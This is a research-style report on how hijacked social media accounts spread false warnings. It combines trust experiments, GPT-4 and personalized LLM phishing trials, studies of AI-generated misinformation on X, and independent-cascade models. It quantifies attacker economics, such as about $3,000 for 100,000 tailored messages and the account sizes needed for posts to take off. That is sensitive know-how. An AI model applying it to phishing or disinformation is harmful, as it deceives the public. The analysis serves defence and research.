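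The Media Insight Project, a collaboration between the American Press Institute and the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, tested how much it matters who shares a news story. In November and December 2016, it showed 1,489 American adults a mock Facebook post linking to an article about the risk of diabetes. The participants had already rated how much they trusted eight public figures, including Oprah Winfrey and the US Surgeon General, on health. The post came from either a figure the participant trusted or one they distrusted.

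In the Media Insight Project's *Who Shared It?*, half the participants assigned to each sharer saw the article attributed to the Associated Press, and half saw the same text attributed to DailyNewsReview.com, a news site the researchers had made up. This produced four groups, so the researchers could vary the sharer while keeping the publisher the same, and the reverse.

| Sharer | Publisher | Called the article well reported and trustworthy | Would share it |
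|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Associated Press | 51% | 38% |
| Trusted | Invented site | 52% | 39% |
| Distrusted | Associated Press | 29% | 23% |
| Distrusted | Invented site | 40% | 26% |

Across both publishers, 51% of participants called the article well reported when a trusted figure shared it, compared with 34% when a distrusted one did, a ratio of 1.5. The publisher's name made little difference when the sharer was trusted. About half the participants could later say who had shared the article, but only 19% could name the publisher. People seem unaware of how much the sharer influences them. In an earlier survey by the same project, 66% of those who got news on Facebook said their trust in the original publisher mattered a lot, and 48% said the same of their trust in the person who posted it.

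In the water case, the newspaper's name should therefore help the hijacker mainly with its direct followers, who see the warning under that name. Ben sees the warning because Ana reshared it. If he behaves like the participants, he will judge it largely by what he thinks of Ana, much as he would if she had reshared a warning from an unknown account, so the hijacked account's credibility advantage should shrink once followers reshare the warning. This is an inference, because participants saw one isolated post from a public figure, not a reshare from a friend.

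The ratio of 1.5 probably overstates the sender effect, because it compares a trusted sharer with a distrusted one, and readers normally have no opinion about a stranger. When the article carried the Associated Press's name, 57% of those who saw a trusted sharer said the sharer made them more likely to trust the information, and 39% of those who saw a distrusted sharer said the sharer made them less likely to. Part of the gap therefore comes from distrust of the sharer. If a stranger would have scored halfway between the trusted and distrusted sharers, the sender effect on belief would be only 1.2.

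*Partisan news recommendations* (Buyens, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,278 Belgians rated news as less credible when the politician sharing it belonged to a party they would not vote for. The result held for different types of news outlet. Someone who hijacks a politician's account would thus gain credibility with some readers and lose it with others.

The academic analysis of the Media Insight data also suggests a modest effect. In *Who Shared It?*, Sterrett, Malato and colleagues (2018) combined five ratings of the article into one score. They found that trust in the sharer accounted for about 4% of the variation between readers, after controlling for the other factors they measured. The sharer still had a larger effect than the publisher. Combining a trusted sharer with a reputable publisher gave no boost beyond their separate effects. The researchers think the sharer's effect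 could be stronger when the reader knows the sharer personally.

Slavík, Lacko and Macek (2025), in *News Credibility on Facebook*, tested whether people respond more to news from a friend they trust and found no effect. They asked 702 Czech students to name Facebook friends who had shared news with them and to rate how honest and well-meaning each friend was. Students then saw a health article that appeared to come from the friend they trusted most, from the friend they trusted least, or with no friend's name attached. The publisher was either an outlet the student trusted or one the student distrusted.

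| Publisher | Most trusted friend | Least trusted friend | No friend named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted outlet | 3.35 | 3.25 | 3.36 |
| Distrusted outlet | 3.05 | 3.06 | 2.88 |

These are average credibility ratings on a five-point scale. Trust in the outlet had a small but clear effect, while trust in the friend had no detectable effect. However, only 44 students saw an article from a low-trust friend, because few people had Facebook friends they rated that low, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. The students also read the article itself, so they had more to judge than the name on it. Slavík and colleagues suggest that the sender may matter more when people see only a headline, and a one-sentence warning about poisoned water is closer to a headline than to an article.

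Likes and shares do not seem to substitute for trust. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception on Social Media*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines each, with randomly chosen numbers of likes, shares and comments. The numbers had no reliable effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were or how willing they were to share them. An attacker who buys likes for a new account may therefore gain little credibility, although the likes could still affect how widely a platform shows the post. The researchers add that the counts may have seemed meaningless to participants outside a real social network.

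### Resharing

Believing a claim makes people more willing to share it, but they can do one without the other. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, Chinese readers who rejected a false claim were less willing to share it. In the Media Insight experiment, 38% said they would share the article when a trusted figure had posted it, 1.6 times the 24% who said so when a distrusted figure had. Far fewer people reshare in practice. *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues, 2012) found that only 0.191% of users reshared a friend's link after seeing it on Facebook.

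That experiment covered 253 million Facebook users over seven weeks in 2010. As with the hijackings on Twitter, similarity between friends can look like spread, since Ana and Ben may post the same link only because both read the same website. The researchers therefore chose user-link pairs at random and removed each link from that user's feed. They then compared how often people shared links they had seen in their feeds with how often they shared the hidden ones. The rate for hidden links was 0.025%, and seeing a friend's post made sharing about seven times as likely. This ratio measures the effect of seeing a post at all, so it is not a sender effect.

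The researchers measured closeness by counting interactions between friends over the previous three months: private messages, comments, appearances in the same photograph and comments on the same post. Among users who had exactly one friend sharing the link, those who had received three comments from that friend were 2.83 times as likely to share it as those who had received none.

Some of that difference comes from similarity. When the experiment hid the link, users were 3.84 times as likely to share it if the friend who had posted it was the closer one, although they had not seen the post in their feeds. The part that seeing the post caused can be estimated by subtraction:

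- Let the sharing rate for a hidden link from a distant friend be 1. If seeing a distant friend's post raises the rate by the average factor of 7.37, the rate becomes 7.37, an increase of about 6.4.
- For a closer friend, the hidden rate is 3.84 and the rate after seeing the post is 2.83 × 7.37, or about 20.9. The increase is about 17.
- Dividing 17 by 6.4 gives about 2.7.

A close friend's post therefore caused about 2.7 times as much resharing as a distant friend's. This estimate is rough because the increase for distant friends was somewhat larger than average, but using a larger factor for them changes the result only slightly. A more serious problem is that close friends may be better at picking links that suit the person who sees them, and a hijacker does not gain that skill by taking over the account. The comparison also leaves out strangers, who might have even less influence than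 distant friends.

Although each close friend had more influence, Bakshy and colleagues found that distant friends caused a clear majority of the resharing because there were so many more of them. This was true on all four measures of closeness, even when a single interaction was enough to count a friend as close. As a hypothetical example, suppose a user sees one link from each of 200 friends, of whom ten are close. If each close friend has 2.7 times the influence of a distant one, the ten close friends count for 27 and the other 190 count for 190, or 88% of the total.

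A hijacker who posts publicly therefore reaches mostly people who barely know the owner, so the average response will be closer to the figure for a distant friend than for a close one. The few followers who know the owner well are easier to exploit by private message, where the hijacker can ask each of them for money or a password. People in the experiment also became more likely to share a link as more of their friends posted it, partly because they saw those posts in their feeds. Hijacking several accounts in the same circle could therefore increase sharing.

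### The size of the sender effect

The ranges below are estimates, because only some of these experiments used a stranger as the baseline and none used a hijacked account. The lower end of the range for clicks combines two separate studies. In the Indiana experiment, 72% of students entered a password after clicking on a friend's link, so at least 72% clicked. In the earlier German experiment, 56% of email recipients clicked on a stranger's link. Dividing 72% by 56% gives 1.3.

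| Response | Likely sender effect | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking a link or giving a password | 1.3 to 4.5 | The low end compares students in different countries, and the high end rests on 15 victims in the control group |
| Believing a claim | 1.0 to 1.5 | The high end uses a distrusted person as its baseline, and the low end comes from an experiment that could have missed a small effect |
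| Resharing a post | 1.2 to about 3 | The low end assumes that strangers fall halfway between trusted and distrusted sharers, and the high end compares close friends with distant ones |

For a false public post, the most relevant range is the one for resharing, and it is small compared with the difference in audience. Even if the newspaper's post got only a hundred times as many exposures as the new account's, a sender effect of 3 would add much less than the newspaper's audience does. The sender effect matters more for a hijacked private account with 90 followers, because the attacker can reach few people and depends on persuading a large share of them.

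## What AI-generated content adds to a hijacked account

A hijacker already has the owner's audience and reputation, so AI adds something only if it makes the messages more persuasive or lets the hijacker send more of them. Most phishing experiments vary either the sender or the writer, but one large trial varied both.

### Sender and writer in one experiment

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, tested 9,129 employees of a large public university, including student workers. Each received one simulated phishing email that appeared to come from inside the university, as if an attacker were using a colleague's hijacked account. Security researchers call this lateral phishing. The emails bypassed the university's filters and came in three kinds:

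- a supervisor asked a direct report to enter information about professional development;
- the university's events address asked staff to reserve glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse;
- an employee the recipient did not know offered a remote job.

GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, wrote one version of each email, and a communications professional wrote the other from the same prompt. The researchers then lightly edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personal detail and urgency, but did not change their style. Each email linked to a page that asked for login details, but the system did not store them.

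| Apparent sender and subject | Writer | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, professional development | Professional | 1,541 | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Supervisor, professional development | GPT-4 | 1,490 | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Events address, eclipse glasses | Professional | 1,591 | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Events address, eclipse glasses | GPT-4 | 1,479 | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Unknown colleague, remote job | Professional | 1,520 | 4.5% | 1.2% |
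| Unknown colleague, remote job | GPT-4 | 1,508 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| All three | Professional | 4,652 | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| All three | GPT-4 | 4,477 | 12.2% | 5.4% |

Across emails written by GPT-4 and the professional, 21.5% of people clicked and 10.9% entered data when the email came under their supervisor's name, compared with 4.7% and 1.1% when it came under an unknown colleague's. People were therefore about ten times as likely to enter data when the email named their supervisor as the sender. Across all three senders, they were only about 1.1 times as likely to enter data when GPT-4 wrote the email as when the professional did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the counts, are about 7 to 15 for the sender ratio and 0.94 to 1.35 for the writer ratio.

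More people clicked on the message that used the supervisor's name than on the job offer, and half of those who clicked went on to enter data, compared with 23% for the job offer.

The tenfold ratio can't be attributed to the sender alone, because the emails also had different subjects. Fake job offers were the most common phishing scheme at this university, and staff received weekly warnings about current scams, so many of them might have rejected a remote job offer from anyone. The eclipse email had a more plausible subject, and 3.3% of its recipients submitted data. The supervisor email's rate was about 3.3 times as high, which is within the range of 1.3 to 4.5 from other phishing experiments. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the sender's effect either, since staff may have had some trust in the events address.

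The sender ratio is also too small because every email came from inside the university, so even the "unknown colleague" had an internal address. A true stranger would lack that advantage and would have to get past the filters. Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire, and on a five-point scale they gave an average of 4.77 to the statement that the internal address had influenced their decision to trust the email. This is weak evidence, because so few people answered and nobody asked those who had resisted.

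The writer ratio has problems too. The trial used only one email for each combination of sender and writer, so it can't separate GPT-4's general skill from the quality of a single message. GPT-4 clearly did better only with the eclipse email, and part of that lead arose before recipients read the text, since 40% opened GPT-4's version and 36% opened the professional's, perhaps because of the subject line. Bethany and colleagues also mark the overall difference in clicks as significant, but their test statistic of 1.84 is just below the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. However, the professional represented the upper end of human ability, so a scammer who writes badly would gain more from GPT-4 than this comparison suggests.

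The results also bear on whether the effects of AI writing and a trusted sender multiply. For data entry, GPT-4's ratio over the professional was 1.04 under the supervisor's name, 1.7 for the events address and 0.8 for the unknown colleague, which shows no consistent pattern. The supervisor's email is the closest to a message from a hijacked trusted account. The confidence interval for that ratio is 0.85 to 1.28, so GPT-4 probably increased data entry by no more than about a quarter. A lack of room for improvement does not explain the small effect, because 89% of the people who received the supervisor's email entered nothing.

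### Messages tailored to each contact

In the university trial, both writers were prompted for a "generic" email, so the trial tested fluent writing rather than tailoring. It also used GPT-4, which is now an old model. Attackers used to spend time tailoring a message to each target, and newer trials have measured what happens when software does it.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, with 7,741 people at another university. The software searched the web for each person's email address and read the first five results. Language models running on the researchers' own computers then summarised what the pages said about the person, chose a sender and wrote an email, at a cost of about $0.03 per message. All the emails came from outside the university, so the trial measures how people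 respond to strangers.

Generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients and automatically tailored ones from 10.0%. According to Phishing Tackle, a security vendor, the rate for generic emails was 4.1% when people wrote them and 3.7% when a language model did. As at the first university, fluent AI text alone brought no measurable advantage. Emails that the researchers tailored by hand did best, at 24.2%. The researchers sent these to only about 100 people, but even the lower end of the confidence interval, about 17%, is well above the rate for automatic tailoring.

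Two smaller trials had different results on how AI compares with skilled people. The older one, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails that followed a set of expert rules called the V-Triad. The newer one used a tool that collects a person's digital traces and writes an email based on them.

| Trial | Participants | Ordinary scam or generic email | Skilled human writer | AI |
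|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) | 112 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 3.9% | 24.2% | 10.0% |

These figures are click rates. AI-written emails drew more clicks than the ordinary email in all three trials, but they matched a skilled person's emails only in the newer small trial, where adding a human editor raised the AI's rate only to 56%. That trial had 101 people and four kinds of email, so if the groups were equal, each rate is based on about 25 people and a gap of 20 points could have gone unnoticed. Czybik and colleagues used modest open models, did not try to optimise the attack, and describe their result as a lower bound. An attacker with a stronger model could probably do better, but how much better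 is unknown.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 56 studies of phishing text from language models, quote an industry report in which AI-enabled phishing gets click rates of up to 54%, against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. These numbers match those of the 101-person trial and may well come from it. If so, the comparison is misleading, because human experts in that trial also reached 54%, so the gap reflects how well researched the emails were rather than whether AI wrote them.

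In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) looked at which details make phishing emails more effective. They asked 180 American workers for their employer, job title, duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project, then had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, write emails using increasing amounts of this information. Participants knew the emails were simulated and said what they would do with each.

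Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of responses when the model was given only the workplace, and in 43.0% when it was given every detail. Among people who would not click, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28%, so a tailored message may go undetected for longer. Wrong details had the opposite effect. One participant rejected an email about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans".

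The most successful emails came from an invented person who mentioned the participant's real colleague, and 47.3% of responses to these were to open the link. The other 58 emails the model wrote from the same full information got about 21%, by subtraction. This suggests that a connection to a known person matters more than the amount of detail, but doesn't establish it, since the model chose each sender and the researchers did not assign senders at random. The model never posed as the colleague, so the study has no direct equivalent of a hijacked account.

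A hijacker is in a better position than the software in any of these trials. The owner's private messages contain accurate, current details about each contact, while a web search may return old or mistaken ones. A hijacker who controls a colleague's chat account can also send the request where people expect it. In Francia's study, 58 of the 62 comments participants made about the channel were negative, often because a real request would have come by chat or phone. Tailoring would probably help a hijacker at least as much as it helps a stranger, but no trial has tested tailored messages sent from hijacked accounts.

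### Sounding and looking like the owner

Followers who know an account's owner may notice when the writing changes. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) tested a mild form of this change by having two AI models rewrite six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020, using four different prompts, and showing unlabelled versions to 214 people. The rewriting had no detectable effect on how trustworthy the posts seemed. Participants recognised AI involvement 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and tended to assume a human writer when unsure.

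One prompt also instructed the model to add an idea that was not in the original post. Readers rated those posts as more trustworthy and more transparent, although the AI had invented the addition. A hijacker could similarly add a false warning to an account owner's old post about the town's water supply.

The experiment did not test imitation, however. The researchers had removed the authors' names, and the readers did not know the authors, so they could not compare the posts with the authors' usual style. Nobody appears to have tested whether friends or regular readers accept an AI imitation of a person they know. That case matters most for hijacked accounts and for software that tries to detect hijackings from changes in style.

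The evidence on voice and video consists of incidents, such as the deepfakes of Elon Musk and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and nobody measured how many more people responded to them than would have responded to text. Video might matter most when followers ask for proof, as they did after the hijacking of Dean Norris's account. AI could supply a clip of any account owner, at any length and with any script, but nobody has tested whether followers would find it convincing.

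AI could also answer followers who ask whether a message is genuine. A hijacker can do this by hand, but not in hundreds of conversations at once. Chen and colleagues list studies in which a language model with synthetic speech holds a phone conversation to extract information, or adapts its messages to the target's replies over several turns. These studies show that such conversations are technically possible. The trials above didn't let the attacker reply, so they probably understate what a patient attacker can achieve, with or without AI.

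AI also lets an attacker write in languages they don't know. A hijacker has to write in the account owner's language, because a Czech newspaper's account that suddenly posted in English would alarm its followers. With a language model, an attacker can use stolen accounts from almost any country. The trials provide little evidence of the size of this benefit, because their human writers were skilled and wrote for people at their own institutions or in their own country.

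### How AI-generated misinformation spreads in practice

Experiments with private emails can't show whether people pass on AI-generated content in public. The best field evidence comes from Community Notes, a system on X where users write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. X shows a note publicly once people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful.

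Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 misleading posts on X that had received a helpful Community Note between January 2023 and January 2025. Using a language model to read the notes, they found 6,024 posts (7.3%) that had been flagged as AI-generated. These posts got 16.9% more reposts and 40.2% more impressions (X's count of views) than the other misleading posts. After the researchers adjusted for topic, tone, media type, and the account's size, age and verification, the differences were 15.9% and 12.3%.

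AI content's advantage was about as large as GPT-4's in the phishing trial, though the two figures measure different things. It is also small compared with differences in audience size, since a 16% increase in reposts would do little for an account with ten followers.

The accounts behind the AI-generated posts were not new, but they were smaller and younger, averaging 596,041 followers against 881,884 and 6.9 years old against 8.3. A few huge accounts raise these averages, and an account usually needs some audience before anyone writes a note about its posts. The study did not check for hijackings, so some of these posts could have come from stolen accounts.

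A language model also rated how believable each post was, and gave the lowest rating to 77% of the AI-generated posts and 62% of the others. The AI-generated posts were about twice as likely to be entertainment, so some people may have shared them because they were funny or striking, without believing them. Reposts are therefore a poor measure of deception, since a hijacker who wants followers to stop drinking the water needs them to believe the claim, not just share it.

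Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts with images or video, up to January 2026. AI had generated the media in 16.3% of the image cases and 12.8% of the video cases. The monthly shares rose over time, often after companies released new image or video generators.

The researchers called a post viral if its total of likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for its month. They divided each category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts, so a value above 1 means that the category was overrepresented among viral posts.

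| Type of misleading media | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Digitally edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Real but miscaptioned | 0.91 | 0.97 |

AI-generated media drew the most engagement, but mainly through likes. Posts with miscaptioned media (real photographs or footage with a false description) drew relatively more reposts and replies. A repost extends a cascade directly, while a like can help only indirectly, if the platform's software then shows the post to more people. Total engagement therefore overstates how well AI-generated content spreads a false claim.

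Both studies miss some of the most relevant posts. A fake so convincing that nobody writes a note about it never enters the data. Chrysidis and colleagues also excluded posts that had been deleted or whose accounts X had suspended. Owners usually delete a hijacker's posts soon after regaining control, so the data set probably leaves out most hijackings. The median time to a first note was 11.3 hours for AI-generated videos, compared with 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones, so a hijacker's false report may do its damage long before a note appears.

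### Does cheap production matter?

Some people doubt that AI will change much, because false content was already easy to produce. Anyone can put a false caption on an old photograph for free, and Chrysidis and colleagues found that this method still accounted for 60% of the misleading images and 76% of the misleading videos in their data. In the doubters' view, deception is limited by how many people want to believe a claim and how many people it can reach. If attackers post a thousand times as much and readers' attention stays the same, most of the extra posts will go unseen.

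OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two influence campaigns that fit this argument. The company had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian and Iranian operators. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators posted AI-written comments on social media, which appeared to draw little attention. An unknown account with no followers can expect the same, even when a language model writes its posts. The Iranian operators also invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under these names.

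The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents. But much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI's comparison of the campaigns found that those that placed false stories in established news outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

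The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the campaigns differed in subject and country as well as in method. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in finding that its product gave the operators little help. But OpenAI's conclusion agrees with the data on cascades, in which an item's popularity depended largely on the size of its biggest broadcast.

But strangers can sometimes build an audience with AI-generated content, probably when many people already follow the subject. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Personas Drive Viral Crypto Scams on X* describes a network of more than ten accounts with AI-generated personas that posted sensational falsehoods about war, went viral and led followers into cryptocurrency scams. The operators made six-figure profits. The entry is a machine-written summary, and it does not explain whether the accounts were new or how they first gained an audience.

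A stolen newspaper account comes with 100,000 followers, so the sceptics' argument that nobody will see the post no longer applies. But if reaching people is the main obstacle, one sentence of plain text from that account may be enough, as it was when the Associated Press's account reported explosions at the White House. AI probably adds little to a single false report from a large account unless followers demand evidence, such as a photograph of the damage or a recording of the mayor.

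Writing messages does become a bottleneck when the attacker holds many small accounts. The typical hijacked account in Thomas and colleagues' 2013 Twitter data had 100 followers. An attacker who controlled 1,000 such accounts and wrote privately to 100 contacts from each would need 100,000 tailored messages. At the $0.03 per message that Czybik and colleagues paid, generating them would cost about $3,000. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need more than eight years of full-time work, and most hijackings in the 2013 data lasted a single day.

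The value of those messages depends on how much tailoring adds when the sender is already a friend. If it raised responses about 2.6-fold, as Czybik and colleagues found for strangers, the attacker would gain a great deal for $3,000. But GPT-4 and the professional did equally well under the supervisor's name, which might suggest that friends respond mainly to the name. If so, the attacker could send everyone the same short note and do almost as well. A trial that sent both generic and tailored messages under a colleague's name would show which is true, at least for email.

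## A model of spread from a trusted account and from a stranger

A private message usually stops with its recipient, but followers can reshare a public post, so the post's final audience depends on many people's decisions. A simple model can combine a hijacked account's two advantages, its audience and its credibility. The reshare rates below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for the same false post from a hijacked account and from a stranger's.

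### The independent cascade model

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, studied how a marketer should choose the first people to receive a new product, so that word of mouth carries it to as many others as possible. In one of their models, the independent cascade model, a person is either active or inactive. In the water case, an active person is one who has posted or reshared the warning. The process runs in steps:

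1. The seed account becomes active by posting.
2. Each newly active account gets one chance to activate each of its inactive followers. The attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, which can differ from one pair of people to another.
3. The followers who become active get their own single chance at the next step.
4. The process ends when a step produces no newly active accounts.

Each attempt is independent of the others. If Ana sees the warning from three accounts, each has a separate chance of getting her to reshare it, and the third is no more persuasive than the first.

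Because each pair gets only one attempt, it makes no difference whether we draw the outcome at random during the cascade or beforehand. We can toss a weighted coin for every link in the follower graph before the post goes out, keep the links where the toss succeeds, and delete the rest. The people who reshare are then those connected to the seed by a path of remaining links.

Kempe and colleagues used this picture to prove that extra seeds bring diminishing returns. The more seeds there are, the more likely a new one is to reach people whom an existing seed would have reached anyway, so an attacker who holds one newspaper in a town gains less from taking a second. They also showed that finding the best possible set of seeds is computationally intractable in general, but that repeatedly adding whichever account helps most achieves at least about 63% of the best result. Hijackers seldom have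 that much choice, since they take the accounts whose owners fall for phishing emails. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, applied the model to state-backed campaigns and found that operators had placed their accounts much better in some campaigns than in others.

### Counting exposures

Calculating the model's result on a real network takes repeated simulation. A branching process gives a quick approximation by assuming that no two resharers have a follower in common, so every reshare shows the post to new people. Four numbers then describe the cascade:

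- F is the number of followers who see the original post, which here means all of them.
- p₁ is the share of those followers who reshare it.
- k is the average number of people who see each reshare.
- p is the share of those people who reshare it in turn.

One reshare therefore causes p × k further reshares on average. This is the reproduction number, R. The seed's followers produce F × p₁ reshares, which lead to F × p₁ × k new exposures. The next step brings R times as many, the one after that R² times as many, and so on. When R is below 1, the sum 1 + R + R² + … comes to 1/(1 − R), which gives:

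expected exposures = F + F × p₁ × k / (1 − R)

Suppose each reshare reaches 100 people and 0.5% of them reshare, so R is 0.5. Suppose also that 0.5% of the newspaper's followers reshare its posts, while only 0.1% of people reshare a post from a stranger.

| Seed | People who see the original | Rate of resharing it | Initial reshares | Later exposures | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New stranger account | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 2 | 12 |
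| Stranger with the newspaper's audience | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Hijacked newspaper | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

The stranger in the middle row represents an attacker who reaches 100,000 people without having their trust, perhaps by buying an advertisement. Comparing that row with the others separates the effect of audience size from the effect of credibility. The larger audience multiplies exposures by 10,000, from 12 to 120,000, and credibility multiplies them again by about 1.7, to 200,000.

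The new account's average of 12 exposures is misleading. About 99% of the time nobody reshares its post, which gets only ten exposures, but the roughly 1% of posts that are reshared get around 210.

A hijacker steals the kind of large starting audience that marketers buy. *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts, Peretti and Frumin, 2016) advises companies to buy a large initial audience and treat any sharing as a bonus, rather than aim for a message that spreads by itself. In one campaign it describes, a detergent company started with 960,954 people and gained only 40,679 more through sharing. In another, an advertising agency paid for about 30,000 views of seven adverts and got about 219,000, even though every advert had an R below 1.

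The branching approximation fits Twitter data fairly well. Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020), in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, rebuilt 7,736 cascades about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 39,547 cascades of tweets containing links. In the referendum data, the number of reshares that each reshare caused followed nearly the same pattern from one step to the next, as the approximation requires. R averaged 0.46 in the referendum data and 0.90 in the link data. Both figures leave out posts that nobody retweeted, and the method of collecting the links favoured large cascades, so 0.90 is probably too high for ordinary posts. *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (2023) applies branching processes only to the early spread of true and false stories on Twitter.

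### Changing the inputs

The assumed reshare rate of 0.5% is about the right size. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that 40 million posts about the 2024 American election averaged 2,108 views and 8.31 retweets, a reshare rate of about 0.4%. In the Facebook experiment by Bakshy and colleagues, the rate was 0.19%.

The gap between the newspaper and the stranger is harder to defend because it implies a sender effect of 5 on resharing, while the experiments on trust suggested a range of 1.2 to about 3. The table below shows how many times more exposures a trusted account gets than a stranger with the same audience. The stranger's rate stays at 0.1% and each reshare still reaches 100 people.

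| R | Sender effect of 1.2 | Sender effect of 3 | Sender effect of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (close to the Facebook rate) | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 (the Twitter link data) | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

With a sender effect in the measured range, credibility increases exposures by between 2% and 100%. The increase gets larger as R rises, because more of the total comes from resharing. It cannot exceed the sender effect, because the original post produces the same number of exposures for both accounts.

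The total is much more sensitive to k. If each reshare reached 150 people rather than 100, R would rise to 0.75 and the hijacked newspaper's exposures would double to 400,000. Outsiders rarely know how many people saw each reshare, so their estimates of a cascade's total audience could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The example seems to overestimate how widely a hijacked account's post spreads. In the table, the newspaper's post gets 500 initial reshares and 500 later ones, or one for every 100 followers. In the only hijacking with a usable count, the Associated Press's false tweet about the White House got about one reshare for every 500 followers before Twitter suspended the account. The two rates are only roughly comparable because the suspension cut the spread short and many of the agency's followers probably never saw the tweet.

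### Posts that spread by themselves

If R is above 1, the sum in the formula grows without limit. In practice, the cascade either dies out early by chance or keeps growing until few new people are left to reach. The size of the seed then affects the chance that the cascade keeps growing.

Suppose that R is 1.2 and that the number of further reshares each reshare causes varies randomly around that average, following the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent rare events. About 30% of reshares then cause no others. Let S be the chance that the chain of reshares starting from one person never dies out. The chain survives if at least one of the reshares it causes starts a surviving chain of its own. The average number that do is 1.2 × S, and under the Poisson distribution the chance of there being none is e^(−1.2 × S). Therefore:

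S = 1 − e^(−1.2 × S)

The positive solution is about 0.31, so a single initial reshare takes off about 31% of the time. Ten independent reshares all fail about 2% of the time (0.69¹⁰), so at least one takes off about 98% of the time.

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives an equation of the same form for the share of a large random network that links join into one connected piece. The seed hardly affects the final size because a cascade that takes off covers the piece that the surviving links hold together, whichever account started it. With R at 1.2, that piece would be 31% of the network. In practice, far fewer of a platform's users reshare a post, because R falls as people lose interest or see the post a second time.

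If R is 1.2 and 0.5% of followers reshare, an attacker needs a stolen account with only about 1,900 followers for a 95% chance of take-off. The new account with ten followers has a chance of about 0.3%, but an attacker who posted from 1,000 such accounts would have a 96% chance that at least one cascade took off, provided the platform didn't act against the accounts. Many fake accounts can therefore replace one stolen account if the post has an R above 1, but such posts are rare. Watts and colleagues report that no campaign run on their sharing software had ever kept R above 1.

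A large seed also saves time. At a growth rate of 1.2, a post takes about 34 steps to go from one reshare per step to 500. The hijacked newspaper starts at 500. That head start may decide the outcome when an owner can publish a denial within half an hour, as staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission did.

### Why credibility matters most at the first step

In the example, the stranger's low credibility affects only p₁. The later rate, p, is the same for both accounts because the Media Insight Project's experiment suggests that Ben will judge a reshared warning mainly by what he thinks of Ana, whichever account she got it from.

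The first step still matters a great deal if the attacker cares about reshares rather than exposures. The hijacked newspaper gets 1,000 reshares in all, five times the 200 that the stranger gets with the same audience, so the sender effect applies in full.

If the attacker wants people to believe the post, the sender's credibility matters in two ways at the first step, affecting how many followers believe it and how many pass it on. Suppose that 30% of people believe the newspaper, 20% believe a stranger and 25% believe a friend who reshares the warning. The hijacked newspaper account then convinces 30,000 of its followers and 25,000 other people, while a stranger with the same number of followers convinces 20,000 and 5,000. The newspaper account reaches 1.7 times as many people as the stranger and convinces 2.2 times as many. This example assumes that followers are 1.5 times as likely to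 believe the newspaper as the stranger, which is at the top of the measured range, so 2.2 is a high estimate.

In the detergent campaign, each person in the initial audience, a company's mailing list, brought in 0.036 others on average. At each of the next four steps, where people had heard about the campaign from someone they knew, the average was between 0.14 and 0.21. People on the mailing list thus behaved like a stranger's audience, while later participants behaved like people hearing from friends. A petition on gun control showed a proportionally smaller rise, from 0.47 to 0.65, and a hurricane appeal showed almost none. Self-selection could also explain the rise, since those who joined through a friend may have cared more about the subject.

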